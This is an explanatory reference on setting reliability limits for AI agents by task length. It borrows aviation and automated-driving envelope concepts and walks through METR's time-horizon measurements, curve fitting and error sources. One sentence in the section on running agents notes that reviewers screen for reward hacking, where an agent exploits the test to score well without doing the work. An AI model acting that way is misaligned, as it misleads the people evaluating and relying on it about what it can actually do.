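# Documenting the Task Length and Complexity Within Which an AI Model Is Reliable

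## What an operating envelope is and how engineers set one

An operating envelope is the range of tasks and conditions within which tests have shown that a system meets a stated standard. Every airliner has a manual that lists its operating limits, such as those on speed, weight and altitude. Makers of driverless cars similarly define the roads and weather their cars can handle. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do long tasks with little supervision, so the people who use them have reason to want the same kind of statement. For example, a company may want an AI system to move its billing records to a new database, a job that would take a skilled engineer a day. Before assigning the job, the manager needs to know whether the system is reliable on tasks of that kind and length.

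The model is the trained neural network, which takes in text or images and produces text. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to complete a task. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools and runs the loop, feeding the result of each action back so that the model can choose the next step. A task is a piece of work with a starting point and some way to judge the result. Its length is the time a skilled human would need to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. Reliability means succeeding at a stated high rate, both across repeated runs of the same task and across tasks of the same kind, so one success is weak evidence of it.

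### Setting limits for aircraft

For a large passenger aircraft, the envelope starts from the strength of the structure. Engineers express the load as a load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. The load factor is 1 g in level flight and 2 g in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. Under the US airworthiness rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), designers first calculate the limit loads, the largest they expect the aircraft to meet in service. They multiply these by a factor of safety of 1.5 to get the ultimate loads. The structure must carry the limit loads without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate loads for at least three seconds without failing. The same factor appears in light aircraft. For example, one small propeller type with a published limit of 3.8 g has a structure built for 5.7 g.

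The manufacturer has to show this strength for each critical loading condition. Calculation can replace testing only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the calculation to be reliable, and the regulator can still demand a test to ultimate load.

The load a wing may meet depends on how fast the aircraft is flying, so designers plot load factor against airspeed instead of relying on a single maximum load. Under the flight-envelope rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), the aircraft must be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the diagram's boundary. The diagram also helps determine the structural limits that pilots must observe.

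Engineers also leave a margin between an aircraft's design cruising speed and the higher dive speed its structure is designed to withstand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design airspeeds* (2026) gives them two ways to set it. They can limit the cruising speed to 0.8 of the dive speed, so a dive speed of 400 knots allows a cruising speed of up to 320 knots. Alternatively, they can calculate how much speed the aircraft would gain if, while flying steadily at cruising speed, it nosed down to a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, held that path for 20 seconds and pulled up at 1.5 g. The margin must cover that gain. It must also be wide enough for gusts, instrument errors and differences between airframes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating Limitations* (2026), the published maximum operating speed may not exceed the design cruising speed, so a pilot who slightly exceeds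 the published limit is still some way below the dive speed.

The flight manual presents the results of this work to the crew in a few pages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations* (2014) requires those pages to give the limits on airspeed, weight and balance, altitude, outside temperature and load factor, along with the minimum crew and the kinds of operation the aircraft is approved for. The manual must also include procedures for malfunctions and emergencies. If a speed limit is due to the compression of air at high speed, the manual must describe the symptoms, the aircraft's probable behaviour and how to recover.

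One compulsory warning concerns manoeuvring speed. Pilots should move the controls fully only below this speed, but rapid, alternating inputs can break the structure at any speed, including below it. A pilot could stay within the limit and still lose the aircraft, because a limit on one variable protects only against the failures that engineers had in mind when they chose it.

### Setting limits for automated driving

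In automated driving, the limits are mostly a list of conditions. Much of the car industry uses the definitions in *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering society SAE International. *J3016* defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. These may include place, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features or traffic. One example in the standard is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route.

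An ODD in this sense records what the designers intended. Judging whether the vehicle drives well enough inside it requires a separate performance standard. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, set such a standard by requiring the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must support the claim that it does with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment.

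In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins says a safety case for such a vehicle must show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A manufacturer that cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow them.

Detecting an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) is hard because conditions can lapse briefly and then recover. SAE International describes a motorway system whose ODD requires visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system carries on by following its map and the car ahead. When they later fade again and stay faded, it prompts the human to take over. The system has to distinguish the first lapse, which does not count as an exit from the ODD, from the second, which does.

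The next step depends on the level of automation. At SAE International's Level 3, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while a person takes the wheel. At Level 4, it has to reach a stable stop, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition, without any help. It might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for assistance. SAE treats this fallback as a separate function from driving because a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. The vehicle may also be outside its ODD during the fallback, so the fallback has to work in conditions that the ordinary driving function wasn't designed for. The billing agent would also need a fallback that works outside its normal operating conditions. If it loses track of its task with half the records moved, it has to stop safely when its judgement is least dependable.

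### The five parts of an envelope

Engineers set envelopes for aircraft and cars in different ways, but both kinds have the same five parts: axes along which difficulty or danger varies, limits on those axes, a margin between each limit and the expected point of failure, the conditions under which the limits hold, and an action to take when the system leaves the envelope.

| Part | Airliner | Automated car | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
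|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Speed, load factor, altitude, weight | Place, road type, speed, weather, light | Task length and other sources of difficulty |
| Limits | Maximum operating speed, maximum load factor | 25 mph, in daylight, on one base | Tasks up to a stated number of hours |
| Margin | 1.5 on load; cruising speed at most 0.8 of dive speed | No fixed factor in the SAE definition | A limit set well below the length at which failures become common |
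| Conditions assumed | Correct loading, minimum crew, approved kind of operation | Good road maintenance; at Level 3, a person ready to take over | Model version, scaffold, tools, permissions, human review |
| Action on leaving | Recovery and emergency procedures | Handover to a person, or a safe stop | Stop, preserve the work, ask a person |

The rest of this reference covers these parts in order, starting with task length and the other axes, then success rates, margins and the settings in which a limit holds. It ends with the documents and restrictions that would put an envelope to use.

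### Limits of the learned component and of the whole system

Machine learning adds a further complication in aviation because a learned component can have narrower limits than the aircraft carrying it. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues use two terms from the European aviation regulator. The operational domain covers the conditions in which the whole system can operate safely, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers those in which the learned component can. For example, an aircraft might be fit to fly day and night while its image recognition works only by day.

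Their worked example is a drone standing in for an air taxi, with an onboard camera and a trained detector that looks for people on the landing spot. The detector's ODD covers altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees either way. These limits come from the ranges in which the team recorded the training data, not from the strength of the drone. Above the altitude range, a person looks too small in the image, and below it, too big.

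Torens and colleagues also automate the check with software that turns the list of limits into a monitoring program. The program compares each limit with flight data and flags any value outside its bounds. They ran it on log files from real and simulated flights, and aimed to use it during flight later. The monitor depends on quantities that a sensor can measure. They give the example that an ODD can easily include the word "cobblestone", but a sensor may struggle to tell cobblestones from concrete.

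The limits can narrow again between a component and the model inside it. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. A learned component for take-off is assigned part of the aircraft's flight envelope, from a standstill to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The model inside it covers only sea level and up, because too few data exist on take-offs below sea level. Cargo aircraft can often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or someone missed a requirement. If someone missed a requirement, the actual operating envelope is wider than the documented one.

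Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the stated limits but belong outside them, because the engineers left out a parameter that matters. An envelope for an AI agent seems especially prone to this fault. The billing migration may be no longer than tasks the agent did well, but it may still go wrong because of an unwritten refund rule that no axis captures.

An agent has the same layers as the aircraft. The model is the learned component, and the scaffold, the tools and the people who review the output make up the rest of the system. A scaffold that compares the new records with the old and undoes a bad batch can make the system reliable on jobs where the model alone is not. A scaffold that discards the model's notes halfway through can make the system unreliable on jobs the model could otherwise handle. A limit measured for one combination of model and scaffold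 therefore applies to that combination, not to the model alone.

### Early proposals for general AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed giving general-purpose AI an ODD. Khlaaf argued that most audits examine a model's general properties without asking where it will be used, and that the lack of a defined envelope makes its risks "intractable" to evaluate. Khlaaf compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. On this view, assessors should evaluate a general model for one intended use at a time rather than for every conceivable task.

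Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application domain, the people involved, how harm could arise (such as through training data or an interface), legally protected characteristics such as age and race, and the organisation's assets. Assessors choose an application, go through every category and subcategory, and list the hazards that arise where these interact. They then rate each hazard by probability and severity, add mitigations, and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

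That method is for finding hazards, and it leaves much of an envelope undefined. Its categories provide no scale for comparing the length or difficulty of finance tasks, so they cannot express a limit such as "up to four hours". Khlaaf placed estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope, so the method gives no success rate either. The manager with the billing job would get a good list of things that could go wrong, but no estimate of how often they do. The method includes monitoring as a subcategory to consider, but it provides no test for when a system has left its domain and no rule for what the system should do then.

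Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use a finer-grained idea, the micro-ODD, a term they borrowed from earlier work. They hold that nobody understands the inside of a learned system well enough to guarantee its behaviour, so simpler, better-understood backup systems should guard it. One backup rarely suits every situation. Radar with emergency braking may be enough for a car in traffic, but on a highway a camera that looks further ahead, paired with speed control, would be better. Each micro-ODD is a set of circumstances matched to one such backup, and a detector recognises the current circumstances and selects the backup.

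The micro-ODD applies to cars and similar machines. Bloomfield and Rushby do not extend it to language models, and it contains no measure of task length. They also argue, more usefully for agents, that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every function and setting. A medical adviser built on a language model has no need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its builders can block them. By this reasoning, an envelope for "database migrations in this company, with these tools" is far easier to set than one for the underlying model.

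### Where the analogy strains

Engineers test an aircraft at a limited number of points and use physics to predict how it will behave between them. If a wing holds at 1 g and at 2.5 g in the same conditions, they can expect it to hold at 1.7 g, because the stress in the metal changes predictably with the load. No comparable law predicts how a model will handle one input from how it handled a similar one. An agent may migrate one database correctly and corrupt another that differs only in its date format. Khlaaf traces the problem to training, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

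This is a serious objection to an envelope in the aircraft sense, a region where every point is safe, but a weaker one to a statistical envelope. Agents tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the trend is regular enough that researchers summarise an agent by its time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve puts the chance of success at a stated rate such as 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that statistically valid testing could give adequate assurance where a use needs only modest confidence, provided the assumptions about the environment and the software hold, but they say the usual benchmarks for AI systems do not qualify. An agent's envelope would then be a claim about its success rate over many tasks, so the manager with a single migration to run would learn the odds for similar jobs.

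The inputs are also open-ended, as they are on roads, where Hawkins notes that no one would claim the published ODD lists are complete. But a car has instruments to measure much of what its ODD contains, such as speed, position and light, while no instrument can measure a task's length from its description. Someone has to estimate the length before the work starts, and the estimate may prove wrong a few hours later, when an old database turns out to hold three incompatible formats. The agent has then left its envelope without any signal as clear as a missing lane line. More testing may not uncover every surprise either. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that difficult cases for self-driving cars do not become rarer as engineers consider more of them.

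AI systems change much faster than aircraft. The 1.5 factor of safety in the 2010 Code of Federal Regulations had not been amended since 1970, and an aircraft type can fly for decades on the evidence its maker gathered for certification, with additions. AI developers replace their models every few months, and scaffolds change in between. A new model may succeed more often overall and still fail at particular tasks the old one handled, so users cannot simply extend the old limits. An envelope that took half a year to measure would describe a system many users had already stopped using. A useful envelope has to name the exact model version and scaffold tested, and the testing has to finish while people still use that combination.

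## Measuring task length by human working time

A limit such as "tasks of up to four hours" needs a unit that applies to any task and any agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled human takes to complete the task. The agent's running time is a poor unit because a faster computer would shorten it without making the task easier. METR estimates each agent's 50% time horizon from its results on many tasks timed this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since applied it to larger sets of tasks.

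### Timing people on a set of tasks

The original suite contained 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Most of the others took between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script to do it. An eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trades by a factor of 30.

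Every task comes with clear instructions and a score that software can calculate. It also has to be a single coherent piece of work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of 1,000 one-hour maths problems, which count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people could share them out. A long task is more like debugging a system in which each fix exposes another fault. The billing migration would be a short task repeated if it meant copying ten thousand records by one fixed rule, but a long task if it meant fixing old formats where one fix interferes with another.

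METR then hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits times that vary by ratios, because a person who takes half the usual time cancels out one who takes twice the usual time.

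People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks outside the single-step set, and the calculation of task length excludes the failed attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

### Running the agents

For each new model, METR first uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then starts six independent runs of every task in a separate test set, whereas Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. Each run has a cap on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers check that the agent had enough tokens and look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the work.

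METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. When the software gives a graded score, a threshold set at human level determines whether the run passes. For most of these tasks, the threshold is the target score that the human testers were aiming for. For a few research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours, it is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

In theory the 1,000 or so runs take about a day, but breakdowns and faulty tasks usually stretch the work to at least one or two weeks. That is still fast enough for models that developers replace every few months, because METR can reuse the human timings, by far the slowest part, for each new model.

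### Fitting the success curve

METR summarises an agent's results with a success curve, which gives the predicted chance of success at each task length. The formula is:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the length of the task in human working time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
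- β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- log is the natural logarithm, which turns equal ratios into equal steps, so going from one hour to two is the same distance as going from eight to sixteen.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant of about 2.718.

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel. The formula then gives σ(0), which is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The same formula can take the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to work out by hand. For two imaginary agents that both have a horizon of four hours, it gives these chances of success:

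| Task length | Agent with β = 1 | Agent with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

On one-hour tasks, the first agent fails one time in five and the second about one time in seventeen, although their 50% horizons are equal. A manager deciding which short jobs are safe to hand over therefore needs either the slope as well as the 50% horizon, or a horizon at a higher success rate.

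METR fits h and β separately for each agent by choosing the pair that makes the observed results most probable. According to a March 2026 METR review of its statistical choices, this means maximising the sum over all tasks of w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)), where S is the agent's observed success rate on the task. The term in brackets falls sharply when the curve predicts near-certain success and the agent fails. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family of similar tasks, so a family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of nine times.

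METR uses bootstrapping to see how far the result depends on the particular tasks. METR draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

The logistic curve is used for convenience and is not based on a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports the same kind of fit on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark because they depend on the choice of human baseline and task family.

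### Reading a time horizon

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, partly because it often writes code in one go and looks up less. The figure also doesn't cover all two-hour work, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and are tidier than most real jobs. Horizons in other fields can be much longer or shorter.

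A task's measured length depends heavily on who is timed. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, since its human testers come to each task without knowing the project. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

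Suppose the company's own database engineer estimates that the billing migration is a day's work. If the same ratios held there, an outsider would need 40 to 144 hours. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the migration would be within the limit by the engineer's estimate but far outside it by METR's measure. Anyone who gives an operating envelope's limit in hours therefore has to specify whose working time those hours measure.

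At its horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. Under the original suite, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. Repeated runs gave all passes or all fails for 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, compared with the 60% or so expected if runs were independent. An agent that has failed at the billing migration is therefore likely to fail again, and the manager may learn more from a trial on a copy of the database than from the horizon.

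### From the first suite to longer tasks

The original suite's tasks were long enough for the models of its time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Between those years, the longest horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

By the end of 2025 the suite was running short of difficult tasks. In January 2026 METR released a new version, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The change of suite altered the horizons of models that had not changed themselves:

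| Model | Horizon on the original suite, in minutes (95% interval) | Horizon on version 1.1, in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR also changed its testing software, though that accounts for little of the difference. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by more than an hour, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The new values mostly lie within the old intervals, so the two sets of estimates are broadly consistent. But a two-hour limit based on the first column would have looked too strict by the second. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

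Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came close to the limit of what the new suite could measure. METR put its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says not to take the specific number literally. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Because the suite had so few long tasks that the model could still fail, the data could hardly distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

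When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. An envelope based on version 1.1 therefore could not credibly include a 50% horizon of 30 hours, however well the agent did.

A suite with longer tasks, TH2, followed in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on it for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. A horizon METR measured in January could therefore be several times too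 short for a model released in December.

### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times carry over into every horizon calculated from them. In its March 2026 review, METR estimated these errors by comparing the times of different people who completed the same task. It also compared later timings with the guesses researchers had made before anyone completed a task. About 80% of single timings were within a factor of roughly 3 of the true length, and 80% of the guesses were within a factor of 4. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32.

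Averaging several people's times reduces the error. Under the same statistical model, if four people complete a task, 80% of the averages fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length. Averaging helps little with the longest tasks in version 1.1, because most of their lengths were guesses.

These errors inflate the strongest agents' horizons, because the tasks with the longest ratings tend to include those whose lengths were overestimated. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though plausible reductions ranged from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

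Timings can also go out of date. Some tasks depend on websites, and *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that these can change after people have done the task. The agent then faces an easier or harder version than the human testers did.

METR nonetheless considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the timings. About 15% of the tasks in version 1.1 are public, and when METR left those out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. The model may simply be good at that kind of work, in which case the billing manager should give the shorter horizon more weight.

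A different task suite can instead raise the estimate. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, estimates a time horizon of 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 21.6 to 62.4 hours. This is three times METR's estimate. For GPT-5, it estimates 14.5 hours, about four times METR's figure.

### Whether difficulty rises evenly with length

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Failures on very easy tasks can distort the fitted curve. METR tested this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edit improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could fall more steeply, and it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

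In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) recommended a more flexible curve called a spline, which smoothly joins several pieces to follow the data. METR had kept the simpler formula partly to make the method easy to understand.

Nguyen and Fithian made such a fit in October 2026, using the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They borrowed from item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, which estimates question difficulty and student ability together from students' right and wrong answers. Their models estimate how difficult each task is for AI models, then use a spline to relate that difficulty to human time. The spline can only stay level or rise, and its steepness is estimated from the data.

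The curve relating human working time to difficulty for the AI models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a 25-minute task in the suite was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

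To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Their point estimates beat a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves were almost the same for the strongest models, so the study changes estimates of recent horizons very little.

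The line relating task length to difficulty may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in version 1.1, which makes it hard to set limits on longer tasks. If difficulty were flat between 10 and 40 hours, a company that cut its limit from 40 hours to 10 for safety would give up a lot of useful work, and the tasks it still allowed near the new limit would be almost as likely to fail as the 40-hour ones.

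Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore be a good ranking of overall ability on the suite even where the conversion into minutes is wrong. An envelope, however, depends on that conversion, because the manager has to compare the length of a particular job with the limit.

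### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, carrying the uncertainty in each task's human time through to the horizons and doubling times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and an error in the same direction on every task, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

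Much of the contrast follows from how the trend is calculated. If METR had rated every task at twice its true length, every agent's horizon would double, but the proportional growth from one model to the next and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues had likewise been more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

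METR's average leaves out failed human attempts, which biases the horizons downward, while noise in the longest tasks biases them upward. Someone who gives up after five hours would probably have needed more than five to finish the task. Taking failures into account raised horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, while METR's correction for noise would lower the highest horizons by about 30%. These corrections come from separate analyses, so they may not cancel out.

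Even the doubling time would be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because METR would then have underestimated the lengths of those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The switch to version 1.1 changed the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

Forecasting is harder still. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. A forecaster may still accept a twofold error in the current horizon, since at a doubling time of 3.6 months it shifts a predicted date by only 3.6 months. For the billing manager, the same error could mean that an eight-hour job thought to be within the limit is actually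 twice the limit.

### Tasks that take weeks

Better timings may not be enough for tasks that take several weeks. Timing people becomes expensive, and Cotra doubts that working time still measures the same thing at that scale. A typical one-hour task, such as fixing one failing test, is almost impossible to divide among several people because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and most projects that take years of work consist of smaller pieces that different people can do in parallel.

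If large projects could be completely split into smaller tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with one agent dividing up the work and others doing the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs an overview might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which leaves out work that people can do in parallel.

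If a limit on an agent applied to the longest chain of dependent steps instead of the total hours, a billing migration that takes one person six weeks might count as a few days, provided most of the tables can move independently. The manager would have to know which tables those are before work starts.

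## Choosing a success rate and a margin

An agent fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, so the horizon is a poor operating limit. It is a good measure of capability because passes and failures are both common near that length, which allows the success curve to be estimated well there. An operating limit needs a higher success rate and a margin for errors in the estimate. The permitted task length falls steeply as the required success rate rises.

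### What success rate a job needs

METR warned in January 2026 that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failure has serious consequences and the output is hard to check.

Suppose the billing migration would take a person eight hours, and a one-hour check catches every bad result. If the agent fails, the person does the job by hand. The agent then saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than one time in eight. Suppose instead that nobody can check the result, and a failure takes 400 hours to repair when it is discovered months later. The agent then has to succeed more than 98% of the time to save time on average. The agent and the task are the same in both cases, so a developer can't pick one success rate that suits every customer.

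*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes assistants from autonomous systems. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review. The paper also cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate far lower than tests of AI agents could demonstrate.

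### The horizon at any success rate

The success curve from the previous section gives the chance of success at each task length. Turning it round gives the task length for each chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

1/p − 1 = (t/h)^β

t(p) = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, β is the slope of the curve, and t(p) is the longest task on which the curve predicts success at rate p. At 50% the bracket equals 1, so t(p) is h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and at 99% it is 1/99. A smaller β makes the curve shallower, so requiring a high success rate shortens the horizon more.

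The shallower of two illustrative curves has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours. Since 1.2 is a tenth of 12, (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 0.1, which makes β about 0.60. The 99% horizon is 12 hours × (1/99)^1.66, or about 21 seconds. The steeper curve has a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Its β is about 0.92, and its 99% horizon is about 3.7 minutes.

| Required success rate | Shallow curve (β ≈ 0.60) | Steep curve (β ≈ 0.92) |
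|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 19 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 5.4 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 99% | 21 seconds | 3.7 minutes |

A margin like the one for aircraft structures adds little reliability here. Dividing the shallow curve's 12 hours by the aviation factor of 1.5 gives a limit of 8 hours, where the predicted success rate is still only 56%. On the steep curve, the same factor gives 6 hours and 59%. An agent's chance of success declines gradually over a huge range of task lengths, so there is no sharp breaking point to avoid. On the shallow curve, a tenfold cut in task length only quadruples the odds of success.

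### How failures on easy tasks bend the curve

The two curves roughly follow METR's March 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. The shallow one resembles the fit to the real data, and the steep one resembles the fit after METR edited out the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. That edit lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. When the two fits are extended to 99%, their limits differ about tenfold, even though the edit left the model's results on long tasks unchanged.

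This happens because the fit heavily penalises failures on tasks where the curve predicts success. A failure at a predicted 99.9% chance of success carries ten times the penalty of a failure at a predicted 50%. A few careless errors on one-minute tasks can therefore outweigh a lot of evidence from longer ones and flatten the whole curve. Flattening lowers the 80% horizon. It also raises the 50% horizon of the strongest models, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

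Results on long tasks can distort the curve's fit on short tasks in the same way. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit both ends separately. As a result, METR notes, an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. A customer who saw that drop would wrongly conclude that the agent had become less reliable on short tasks.

METR tried various other curves on the same data. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even trivial tasks kept some chance of failure. METR chose this figure because research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another curve gave all models the same slope. Several dropped the formula and followed the observed success rates, for example by averaging over all tasks within a factor of two in length. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve moved the 50% horizon by a factor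 of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

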